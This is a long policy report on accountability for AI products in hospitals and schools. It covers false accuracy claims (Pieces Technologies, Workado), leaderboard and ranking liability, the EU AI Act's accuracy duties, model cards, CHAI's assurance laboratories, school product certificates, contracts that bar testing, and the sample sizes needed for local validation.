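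Simulated pupils might offer a compromise between a rubric and a trial. Edtechinsiders describe EduClaw-Bench, which follows simulated learners for 30 days. Almost none of the systems tested kept up strong tutoring for that long. But Adak and colleagues report that simulated students still differ from real ones in the errors they make and in how they learn, so a developer who trains a tutor on simulated students could end up with one that works only for them.

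The argument that trials go out of date is stronger for questions about which model is best this month than for questions about design. The Turkish result concerns the difference between giving hints and giving answers, and Fesler and colleagues expect such findings to carry over to other settings better than most. A district could use a benchmark to reject models that make too many mistakes, then run its own trial of how pupils should use the model it picks. For Sumner County's staged introduction of Coursemojo, that would mean giving both halves of the sixth grade the same reading test, taken without the tool, and publishing the results.

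## Who is legally answerable for a false score or a faulty ranking

When a hospital or school district buys an AI product because of a false score or a faulty ranking, the law treats the company that advertised the score very differently from the body that published the ranking. The company is making a claim about something it sells, and US officials can act against advertising that is false or lacks evidence. They have obtained binding promises from two AI companies over advertised accuracy. A body that publishes a ranking often sells nothing to the reader, and it can argue that the order of its list is an opinion. Nobody seems to have held an AI leaderboard legally answerable for a wrong rank.

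### The error rate that Pieces Technologies advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. In September 2024 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an agreement with Pieces about its advertised rates of hallucinations, or statements made up by an AI system. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which are the same rate. Paxton called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and potentially deceptive to hospitals.

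Paxton's office doesn't appear to have published a rate of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether the claim was wrong, or by how much. The claim would certainly have been hard to prove. By the calculation that gave an upper limit for OpenEvidence's 660 correct answers, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 contains one. A clinician who spent five minutes checking each summary would need 25,000 hours. A program could check them faster, but Pieces would then have to know how often the program misses an error. Even a large study of 10,000 summaries, all without a severe error, would only support a claim of about one in 3,300.

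The rate also depends on what counts as severe and on whether errors are counted per sentence or per summary. If a summary has 30 sentences, one error in 100,000 sentences is one in about 3,300 summaries. Pieces said that the industry had no common way of classifying hallucinations, according to HIPAA Journal. That is a reasonable answer to an accusation of lying, but also a good reason to publish the definition of a severe error alongside the rate.

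If Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark, the agreement requires it either to explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell customers about known limits and harmful uses of its products. It paid no fine and conceded nothing about the number. It told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it reported the rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one.

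### Workado and the borrowed 98%

The second case is much better documented. Workado, a company in Arizona, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98.3% accurate at telling human writing from text by ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. It told customers that AI-written text could affect how professors grade essays. In its *Complaint*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, traces the 98.3% figure to a model that Workado had neither built nor tested.

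Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published the model and their test results. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the results on academic text, but sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had tested that kind of text too. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

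The lower figure is easy to misread. In its April 2025 press release, the Federal Trade Commission called 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" and credited it to independent testing. The testers were independent of Workado, but they had built the model. And 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that it caught, which leaves out how it treated human writing. If both results came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts (the complaint doesn't give the mix), the share $x$ of human texts that it classified correctly follows from

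$$0.745 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.532) + \tfrac{1}{2}x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.958$$

So the detector would have missed nearly half of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, it would flag 53 of those and 38 human-written ones. A teacher who acted on every flag would be wrong in about two of every five cases. The teacher would not have expected that error rate from either the 98% or the 53% figure.

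The FTC's advertising rules require a company to have adequate evidence for a claim when it makes it, so the FTC didn't have to prove that the detector was bad. The complaint alleges that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The detector did score 98.3% in a test, but on the wrong kind of text.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025 and normally lasts 20 years, contains no fine. It bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence at the time, and it makes the company email its subscribers about the settlement. It also lists the test records that Workado must keep:

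- the test protocols and any changes to them, with the reasons for the methods and metrics
- the test data, where they came from, and how many items of each class they contained
- any processing of the data, and how it differed from the processing of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training and test data apart
- the reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected use
- all statistical analyses, including preliminary ones

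For five years after an advertised claim last appears, Workado must also keep any test or complaint that calls the claim into question. A company under this order that ran a benchmark ten times and advertised only the best result would have to keep all ten results, and the FTC could demand them at ten days' notice.

The public has no such access. Two advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to require independent testing, but it declined, saying the duty to hold evidence was enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a further duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't contain that duty, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision about a public statement. The FTC told both groups that it had made no modifications, so the analysis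 may describe an earlier draft. Without a required summary, a school has to rely on the company or the FTC to know whether Workado's next accuracy claim is supported.

### How far the advertising cases reach

Both cases ended in agreements that bind only the two companies, so no court decided what counts as a false benchmark score. But the duty to have evidence for advertising claims is general, and it would plausibly cover a vendor that advertises a high score from a model leaderboard as its own product's score, because that is close to what Workado did.

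OpenEvidence's perfect score would be a harder case. The company attributed the score to Darwin, the model that earned it, and readers could find out that it covered 660 questions. The FTC judges an advertisement by how its intended audience would understand it. Doctors know more about medical exams than most people do, but they may not know that MedQA has 1,273 test questions. No regulator appears to have questioned the claim, and none seems to have issued a comparable order in 2026 over a test score for a medical or educational AI product.

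Competitors have more reason than regulators to look closely. Under the federal Lanham Act, a company can sue a rival whose false advertising costs it business. If the advertisement claims that tests prove something, the competitor can win by showing that they don't. Scientific papers have more protection. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected such a suit over a published comparison of lung drugs for premature babies, holding that conclusions drawn from honestly described data in a live scientific debate aren't false advertising. Under that decision, a company that sued over its place in the NYU study or NOHARM would have to show that the researchers had invented or misdescribed their data.

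A buyer usually seeks a remedy through its contract. A hospital that writes the advertised error rate into the contract, with a definition and a way to measure it, can enforce that rate without a regulator. If the score appears only in the sales presentation, the contract may well exclude it. Fraud law applies in extreme cases, but the charges against the founder of AllHere, the company behind the Los Angeles school chatbot, concern what she told investors.

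### The inquiry into U.S. News' hospital rankings

The closest precedent for holding a ranking's publisher to account is the San Francisco city attorney's investigation of U.S. News & World Report, which publishes the best-known US hospital rankings. In June 2023 the city attorney, David Chiu, wrote to the company to question its method. When it refused to answer, he issued two subpoenas (formal demands for information) in January 2024. According to one subpoena (San Francisco City Attorney, 2024), he was investigating the company's advertising about its rankings and its failure to disclose payments from the hospitals it ranked.

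The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss and Anti-SLAPP Motion to Strike* (2024) reproduces all 14 questions. About half concerned money, such as what each hospital paid to display a "Best Hospitals" badge. The others resemble what an auditor might ask the operator of an AI leaderboard. Why did cystic fibrosis treatment count 19 times as much as sickle cell treatment in the children's ranking? Why did the company think that outcomes at least 18 months old described hospitals today? Why did it rank hospitals in ophthalmology, psychiatry and rheumatology by opinion surveys alone?

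U.S. News sued the city the day before the deadline, arguing that the subpoenas violated its right to free speech. In a brief supporting the company, *U.S. News & World Report v. Chiu* (2024), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called the rankings non-commercial speech with full constitutional protection and warned against treating an official's disagreement with editorial choices as a consumer protection matter. That worry seems fair for the question about cystic fibrosis, since there is no correct weight for a city attorney to enforce, but it's much less convincing for the payments.

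The court dismissed the suit in May 2024 without ruling on that argument, because the dispute wasn't ready for a federal court. The subpoenas carried no automatic penalty, Chiu hadn't asked a state court to enforce them, and U.S. News could raise its objections there if he did. The company also had to reimburse the city for part of its legal costs, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Federal court dismisses U.S. News and World Report’s baseless lawsuit* (2024).

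U.S. News appealed, and the two sides settled in April 2025. Chiu, who has subpoena powers, had spent nearly two years on the case. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney reaches settlement with U.S. News & World Report* (2025), the company had to state on its ranking pages that it may earn revenue from some of the hospitals, link to an explanation of how, and publish an opinion piece by Chiu. The disclosure matters to readers because one hospital had acknowledged paying $42,000 to use the badge for a year. But the listed terms don't require the company to change its method or answer the questions about it.

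Officials have a stronger case when a company can buy its rank. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that lenders had paid for higher positions in rankings the site called objective. An AI leaderboard that secretly sold places would presumably face the same charge, but one that weighted its criteria badly in good faith probably wouldn't.

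### Credit rating agencies

US courts have considered the free-speech defence most often in cases about credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against a Colorado school district that had sued the rating agency Moody's over a negative comment about its bonds. The court treated the comment as a protected opinion that the district couldn't prove false. A decade later, a New York court refused to protect ratings that agencies had supplied to a small group of investors, because they didn't contribute to public debate. On this reasoning, a free public leaderboard seems more likely to be protected than a private evaluation that a developer or hospital commissions.

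Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage investments that later collapsed, and the sellers of those investments paid for the grades. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress declared that rating is a commercial activity and should carry the same kind of liability as auditing. That declaration can't override the Constitution, but the act and the rules that followed gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) many requirements to enforce. An agency registered with the SEC must keep its sales staff out of rating decisions, publish its methods, tell users about significant errors and changes, disclose how its past ratings turned out, and preserve its records. The SEC examines each registered agency every year.

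In 2024 six credit rating agencies paid more than $49 million in total because they had failed to preserve staff messages, as their record-keeping duties required. The SEC didn't have to show that any rating was wrong, and federal law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

The Dodd-Frank Act also tried to increase credit rating agencies' liability for their ratings. It repealed a rule that had shielded agencies when a company quoted their ratings in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies quote their ratings. Some sales legally required a quoted rating, so SEC staff had to let the sellers leave it out.

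The largest settlements also concerned what credit rating agencies had said about themselves. In 2015 Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits in which the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia alleged that it had called its ratings objective and independent while letting business interests influence them. The company didn't admit breaking the law. For AI leaderboards, a statement such as "we test every model under the same conditions" is probably a greater legal risk than the rank itself, because a court can compare the statement with the test records.

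### ESG ratings in the European Union

Even without a First Amendment, the European Union regulates the providers of ESG ratings but not the ratings themselves. These ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and different providers often disagree about the same company, much as the medical evaluations disagreed about OpenEvidence. Since July 2026 an EU regulation has required ESG rating providers to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority. They must publish their methods, manage conflicts of interest and handle complaints. A provider that combines the three subjects in one grade must disclose the weight of each. The authority can fine a provider up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking these rules, but it may not interfere with the content of a rating or the method.

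This division also seems right for AI. Anyone can check whether the operator of a healthcare index gave office work the 25% weight it published, even though nobody can say in general whether 25% is the right weight.

### Which duties would suit an AI leaderboard

| Duty in other fields | Fit with AI leaderboards |
|---|---|
| Disclose payments from rated companies and ownership ties | Good, and cheap |
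| Publish methods, changes and errors | Good; some operators already do |
| Keep records that an inspector can see | Good for the operator's own tests, harder where a model has since been withdrawn |
| List ratings that were started and never published | Good |
| Keep sales staff out of rating decisions | Good for companies, unrealistic for a university team of four |
| Report how past ratings turned out | Poor for now |
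| Pay damages for a wrong rating | Poor |

The first duty would have applied to Scale AI, which ranks Meta's model first on its tutoring leaderboard without mentioning that Meta owns 49% of the company. The fourth duty is less well known, and it fits Arena closely. To expose issuers that shop around for the best rating, EU rules require credit rating agencies to publish a list of everything submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer never orders a final one. An equivalent list on Arena would have shown that Meta tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release, without having to reveal their scores.

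Reporting how ratings turned out works for credit because borrowers either repay or default, so anyone can later count how many top-rated bonds failed. A ranking of the "best model for healthcare" has no comparable event to check it against. The trials in Kenya and the GRE tutoring study show how hard it is to observe outcomes even for a few systems, and most models on a leaderboard will be obsolete before anyone could run similar studies on them.

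Damages for a wrong rating would be hard to justify and probably harder to win. A hospital would have to show that it relied on the rank, that a correct rank would have changed its choice, and that the other product would have done less harm. Where many products are statistically tied, the claim could fail on the second point alone. US courts also tend to limit claims for careless information to the people it was meant to guide, which seldom includes every visitor to a free website. Operators might also withdraw the information, as the credit agencies did. Those with the least money for lawyers would withdraw first, including university teams that have no stake in which product ranks highest.

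Someone would still have to impose the duties that fit. Regulators began overseeing credit ratings partly because banking and investment rules relied on them, but no law seems to require a hospital or school to consult an AI leaderboard. The FTC's authority over deceptive practices generally excludes genuine non-profits, so it could apply to Artificial Analysis or Scale AI more easily than to a university. In the meantime, the hospitals and developers that pay for evaluations could require disclosure in their contracts.

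### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on the companies that make AI systems and on some of the organisations that use them. It doesn't regulate leaderboards as such, and its accuracy rules cover "high-risk" systems. In education, these include software that decides admissions, assesses learning (including when the result steers what a pupil does next) or watches for cheating in tests. An AI system that marks pupils' work is therefore covered, and a tutor that picks the next exercise from its own assessment of the pupil probably is too, but a chatbot that only answers questions may not be.

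In medicine, the main group is AI that needs an outside body's approval under medical device law, either as a medical device or as a safety component of one. Systems that triage emergency patients are on a separate list. Software that only drafts notes, as in the hospital committee example, might fall outside both groups, depending on what its maker says it is for.

A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose and maintain it throughout its life. In the instructions for use, the maker must state that level, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. The maker must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and keep a technical file with dated and signed test reports for ten years. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap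 for small companies.

The act sets no minimum score and names no benchmark. It only asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and they are late. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, that delay helped push back the deadlines in July 2026. The dates now in force come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

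| System | Accuracy duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk education software and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The 2030 deadline in the last row appears in a provision about systems already on the market, so a new marking tool sold to a state school in 2028 would have to comply at once. The law firm Cooley describes the deadline more broadly, as applying to high-risk systems for public authorities in general.

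Under the generous exemption for older systems, a company that has lawfully sold one copy of a product before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without declaring its accuracy, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Replacing the language model inside a product ought to count as a significant change, but the regulation is unclear on this. If it doesn't count, a school could buy a product in 2029 with a new language model and no declared accuracy.

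Most of the act could also stop applying directly to medical devices. The July regulation made that change for machinery by moving it to a part of the act's product list where sector law governs instead. It left medical devices where they were, but lets the Commission switch off particular duties where sector law gives equivalent protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a revision of the medical device rules, would, if adopted, change the same list and treat medical devices much as machinery is treated now.

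An outside body checks the numbers declared for a medical device before it is sold, whereas makers of education software generally check their own. These makers must still register their systems in a mostly public EU database and attach the instructions for use. From December 2027, a school in Ohio should therefore be able to read the declared accuracy of a marking tool that is also sold in Europe. US law gives the school no similar right, apart from rules on model cards for some health software.

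The EU's AI Office supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for some sectors. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The AI Office can demand access to a system, order a company to retain its data and appoint outside auditors. Chiu lacked these powers when he questioned U.S. News, but they apply to AI systems, not to rankings of them.

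A declared accuracy figure can still be true but unhelpful. Epic's original figures for its sepsis model were correct by Epic's own definition of sepsis, and a maker could declare a similar figure in good faith. The duties to test for the intended purpose and to disclose known influences on accuracy should catch the worst mismatches, such as a detector trained on research abstracts and sold for use on blog posts. Whether they would catch a mismatch like Epic's depends on how strictly the authorities interpret "appropriate", which neither the maker nor the buyer can know without finished standards.

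EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product. Under these rules, a software maker can owe damages for injuries caused by a defect even if it was not negligent. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, which could include its test records. The rules do not cover information alone, so a patient harmed by a badly tested device could sue its maker but would probably have no claim under them against the website that ranked the device first.

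## Model cards, registries and assurance laboratories

Most hospitals and school districts will never take an AI vendor to court, so their main protection is what they can inspect before they sign a contract. For now, a federal rule requires the company behind a US hospital's record software to disclose to the hospital how it built and tested a sepsis alert. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026, and school districts never had an equivalent.

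### The federal disclosure list

The rule, known as HTI-1, comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the requirements for certified record software. Hospitals need this software to take part in some Medicare programmes. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had certified software.

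Since January 2025, developers whose certified software comes with a predictive tool have had to show users 31 "source attributes" of that tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay, and Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), a law firm's note, describe what they cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
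- its intended use, patients and users
- its known risks and limits
- the data behind it, both in training and in use
- how the developer validated it, including on outside data, and how well it performed
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

In effect this is a compulsory model card. The developer of the record software fills it in only for tools supplied with that software. A hospital that adds a tool from another company has to get the information itself.

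The rule also lets developers mark some attributes as unavailable, including external validation, results on data from elsewhere, and studies of the tool's effect on patients. These are among the attributes a buyer would most want to see. A card can therefore comply with the rule and still contain no evidence from outside the developer's own data. Certification doesn't involve an independent rerun of the developer's tests either. A card for Epic's first sepsis model could truthfully have given Epic's own AUC. A careful reader of the card might have asked how Epic defined sepsis, but couldn't have recalculated the figure.

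### Why ONC is removing the list

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC wanted to drop the model cards because nobody had shown that they were clinically useful, and because the White House favoured less regulation of AI.

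ONC significantly scaled back its proposal in the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The rule removes 14 criteria and leaves 39 untouched, Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It still removes the model cards completely, along with developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the information up to date. GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review by Congress's audit office, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December, so the old list still legally applies in early December.

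The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule and assumes that developers save $108.1 million a year indefinitely, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, broadly welcomed the rule while still studying the details.

ONC's best argument is that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but replies that the cards were mainly needed by the committees that buy AI tools and oversee their safety, rather than by clinicians on a night shift. Some public commenters made the same point, and a large majority of the comments opposed the proposal to remove the cards. The reply seems right, because a purchasing committee may read a card only once, before it buys, and how often clinicians opened the cards is poor evidence of whether that one reading was useful.

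ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But many of the tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule places the duty on hospitals, which must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. Until now, hospitals could look for these inputs on the card. From 28 December they will still have this duty, but vendors will no longer have to supply the information.

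Developers may keep some of the cards anyway. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC argued that developers were unlikely to remove a widely used function just because certification no longer required it. That is plausible for the screens that display the cards, which developers have already built, but less so for the contents, which somebody has to revise whenever the model changes. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with each model update. Large hospitals can probably get such a clause, but small clinics that accept a vendor's standard terms probably can't.

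### CHAI's plan for assurance laboratories

A model card filled in by the developer can be complete but inaccurate. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Microsoft and Google, wanted someone other than the developer to test the models. In a January 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, several of its leaders, together with officials from ONC and the FDA, proposed a nationwide network of assurance laboratories.

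CHAI describes a plan in which it would certify laboratories to test vendors' models on real health data. Each model would get a public report card that served as independent validation of the vendor's claims. Besides measures such as the AUC, the laboratories would weigh the costs and benefits of acting on a model's output and consider whether a hospital had the staff to do so. This would have been relevant in Michigan, where nurses complained about the number of sepsis alerts.

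The main objection was that large companies and hospitals would be policing themselves. CHAI's members build AI products, buy them and hold the patient data needed to test them. A laboratory run by a big hospital could have to test a competitor of a product the hospital had helped develop. In 2024 Republican members of Congress told the FDA that fee-charging laboratories made up of competing companies could give incumbents an unfair advantage, and that the plan could look like regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own oversight. Small developers also worried that testing might be a serious expense for them, though large companies could easily afford it.

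In October 2024, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) partly addressed concerns about its laboratories' independence with draft certification rules that required them to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure helps readers discount a suspicious result, but it wouldn't have changed who chose the laboratories. The best argument for using large health systems as laboratories is that few other organisations have enough patient records to test a model properly. That is a good reason to use their data, but they wouldn't need to control the scoring as well.

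The plan then lost its federal support. The officials from ONC and the FDA had left CHAI's board by the end of 2024, and in October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, said publicly that the department didn't support the organisation. No national network of certified laboratories issuing public report cards appears to be operating. It's hard to say how much political opposition contributed, because the plan also needed developers willing to pay for a test that no law required.

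### CHAI's model card registry

CHAI runs a public registry of model cards. According to its August 2026 case study, *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption*, developers fill in a standard card and publish it themselves, with supporting documents if they wish. The registry doesn't certify or recommend products, and the case study doesn't mention assurance laboratories or any independent check of a card's contents.

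The registry is therefore less independent than the laboratories would have been, but it can't shut a small competitor out of the market, which was the critics' other fear.

A model card's main benefit is to save time. The 15 health systems that CHAI brought together reported spending between two weeks and two months reviewing a single AI product. Missing documents and repeated requests to vendors took up much of that time. The systems differed in size and experience but asked very similar questions, such as how the developer had validated the model and what would happen if its performance changed. Nabla, whose software drafts clinical notes, had little to write from scratch when it published a card. Its head of information security said that much of the information already existed but hadn't been formally documented.

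CHAI is promoting its own registry here and doesn't report how much time a card saves. Participants also found that the cards left out operational matters they considered equally important, including continuous monitoring, incident handling and vendor governance.

A card like Nabla's describes the product on sale, so it would be more useful than a ranking of language models to the hospital committee that wanted software to draft visit notes. The card would still be the vendor's own account, but publishing it gives the vendor some reason to be careful, since a false error rate could lead to the kind of investigation that Pieces Technologies faced over its advertising. The committee can also ask for the test files behind any number on the card, and take a refusal into account.

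### What certificates for school products check

Education companies publish even less. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, scored the public information from more than 100 companies that sell AI products to schools, giving up to two points in each of eight categories. Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* reports an average total of 4 out of 16. The companies did best at describing what their tools were for, averaging 1.2 points, and close to worst on testing and evaluation, averaging 0.28. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, the center's senior technologist, pointed out that a company that hasn't meaningfully tested its tool has nothing to disclose.

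The rubric rewards openness, so a company could score well by publishing a candid account of poor results. Certificates go further in that somebody usually reviews the product or its documents, but, as EdReports found, few of them cover learning:

| Scheme | Privacy | Safety | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| iKeepSafe's student privacy certificates | Yes | No | No |
| Common Sense Media's privacy ratings | Yes | Partly | No |
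| Digital Promise's certificate for responsibly designed AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Digital Promise's certificate for research-based design | No | No | Only whether the design draws on research |
| Product standards of the UK's Department for Education | Yes | Yes | Only through rules about design |
| Evidence tiers in US federal education law | No | No | Yes, in the top three of four tiers |

A district that sees a badge on a sales page therefore needs to know which kind it is. A privacy certificate is worth having, since leaked pupil records can do lasting damage, but it is not evidence that the product will improve pupils' results in mathematics.

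The UK Department for Education published its expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and reissued them as revised standards in January 2026. They cover areas such as filtering harmful content, monitoring, security, data protection and testing. The revision added pupils' cognitive and emotional development, so suppliers are now expected to consider whether their tools do pupils' thinking for them. This addresses learning more directly than most safety schemes do, but it is still a rule about design, and in the Turkish experiment even a tutor designed to give hints did no better than a textbook. The standards are guidance, and products do not have to pass an official test.

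The US evidence tiers come from the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), a federal education law of 2015. "Strong" evidence requires a well-run randomised trial, and "moderate" evidence requires a study with a comparable group that didn't use the product. "Promising" evidence can come from a correlational study that allows for other differences between pupils. The lowest tier, "demonstrates a rationale", requires only a research-based reason to expect that the product will work and some effort to study its effects.

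### Bellwether's proposals for state purchasing

The *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026), from the education non-profit Bellwether, reports plenty of frameworks for the safety of AI tools but very little on whether the tools work. Bellwether wants states to decide which outcomes matter before they invite bids, and to make each vendor name the teaching problem its product solves. It also wants vendors to explain how the product keeps pupils from getting instant answers, disclose their benchmark results, and describe how they retest the product after changing a model or prompt.

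These are good questions, and the last would have been useful to OpenEvidence's users, whose default model changed without their choice. Bellwether's advice on the standard of proof is weaker. It recommends the "promising" and "rationale" tiers as the more flexible options because AI tools change so quickly. A product can reach the "rationale" tier, the lowest, without any evidence that pupils learn from it. A "promising" study could also mislead if it relied on practice scores, as the Turkish experiment showed. A state that accepts these tiers should at least require a test that pupils take without the tool.

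Bellwether also treats retrieval from vetted educational content as a useful signal of quality, since it shows that the vendor has invested in good material. That is weak evidence too, because products that use retrieval ranked both above and below general models in the medical evaluations.

Two other Bellwether proposals would have helped in Los Angeles. Vendors would disclose how they are funded and have a plan in case they leave the market, as AllHere did. States would keep evaluating products after purchase and consider publishing the results. Bellwether says state education agencies typically lack the technical capacity to examine vendors' claims in depth, so it suggests using university researchers as outside reviewers or buying jointly with other states.

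### Contracts that forbid testing

A contract can bar a buyer from testing a product even when the buyer has the money and staff to do so. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a start-up that offered a prominent law school an AI licence whose terms prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school had its own AI committee and experts in AI governance but nearly signed anyway. Last-minute negotiations removed the restrictions.

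Ho and colleagues suspect that the clause may have been standard wording in the vendor's form, or that the school had more bargaining power than it realised. Either explanation disadvantages a small district, which may accept the form unchanged. Database companies have used such clauses since the 1980s to stop customers from publishing benchmark results. Programmers call them DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose tests had annoyed Oracle.

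The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* warns that school contracts can limit audit rights too, and that many districts lack the capacity to evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate better terms. It does not count such contracts. The evidence shows that restrictions exist and that buyers can easily miss them, but not how common they are in hospitals or schools.

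Federal agencies have better protection because the White House budget office requires them to test high-impact AI before deployment, in conditions that reflect real use, and forbids contracts that prevent them from testing it. These instructions probably cover hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not private ones.

States could give districts something similar. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes model contracts that include access to performance documents, annual updates and a right to an independent audit. Before buying a high-risk system, a district would also have to record its error rates, who had validated it and whether the tester had a financial interest in the sale. But the memo is mainly about safety and civil rights, and the Federation defines high-risk systems as those that affect matters such as discipline, placement or grades. The pre-purchase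 requirements would therefore probably not cover an AI tutor whose only fault was poor teaching.

A contract that grants a right to audit should also specify what that right includes. A clause that only lets a district read the vendor's own documents is much weaker than one that lets it run new tests, hire an outsider to run them and share the results with other districts. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited, but leaving these terms out of the contract makes a dispute more likely.

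### Shared laboratories or local tests

If the contract allows testing, a buyer can rely on a laboratory that tests products for everyone, or it can test the product on its own patients or pupils. The usual argument for the laboratory is that it costs less. Nobody seems to have published figures comparing the two, and CHAI's case study reports that reviews took two weeks to two months but doesn't give staff hours. The GRE tutoring trial gives a rough idea of the potential savings. It offered its participants more than $120,000 in total. Few districts would spend that much on testing for one purchase, but 100 districts could split the bill for about $1,200 each. They would also get results for 13 tutors from the same test, which separate local trials couldn't provide.

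Numbers of people may be a bigger obstacle than money. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a sepsis alert catches 60% of cases, give or take 5 percentage points. With a sensitivity of $p$ and a margin of $m$, the number of sepsis cases it needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 369$$

If 5.9% of patients have sepsis, as in Michigan, a hospital would need about 6,250 stays to collect enough cases. At 2,000 stays a year, that would take about three years, and the vendor might well have replaced the model by then. With only 50 cases, the margin of error would be almost 14 percentage points either way.

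Schools have the same problem. To detect a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation reliably, a simple trial needs about 1,570 pupils in each of two groups, or more than 3,100 in total. Many US districts have fewer pupils than that across all grades combined. Adjusting for earlier test scores can reduce the number needed, but assigning whole classes rather than individual pupils to each group increases it.

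A small buyer can't fully validate a product alone. A shared laboratory could collect enough cases quickly, but its results might not hold at any particular site. For example, Epic's second sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds in Michigan and at Emory. A laboratory that pooled their patients could precisely estimate the model's combined sensitivity at a single threshold, but the figure would be wrong for both hospitals. CHAI's own plan called for tests that considered staff availability, which varies between hospitals and which an outside laboratory can't observe.

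A large shared test is therefore better at finding rare errors and small differences between products, while an on-site test is better at finding a bad threshold, a missing data feed or an alert that nobody has time to answer, often with a small sample. A clinic that checks 50 AI-drafted notes and finds no serious errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such notes contain one. That sample is far too small to support a claim like Pieces Technologies', but it would catch a product that was failing badly.

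Everyday records can add to this at little cost. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals log which alerts their staff override and which outputs they reverse, and cites records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't. That figure shows officials how much the system depends on clinicians, which no benchmark score would have revealed. It isn't an error rate, because an AI may be right to refer a doubtful case to a person. The records became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

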